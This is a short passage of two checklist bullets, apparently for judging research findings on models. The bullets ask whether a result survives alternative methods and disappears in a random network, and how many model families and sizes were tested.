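- **Alternatives:** Does the result survive other reasonable choices of method, and does it disappear in a random network?
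- **Models:** How many families and sizes did the researchers test, and did the effect change with size?
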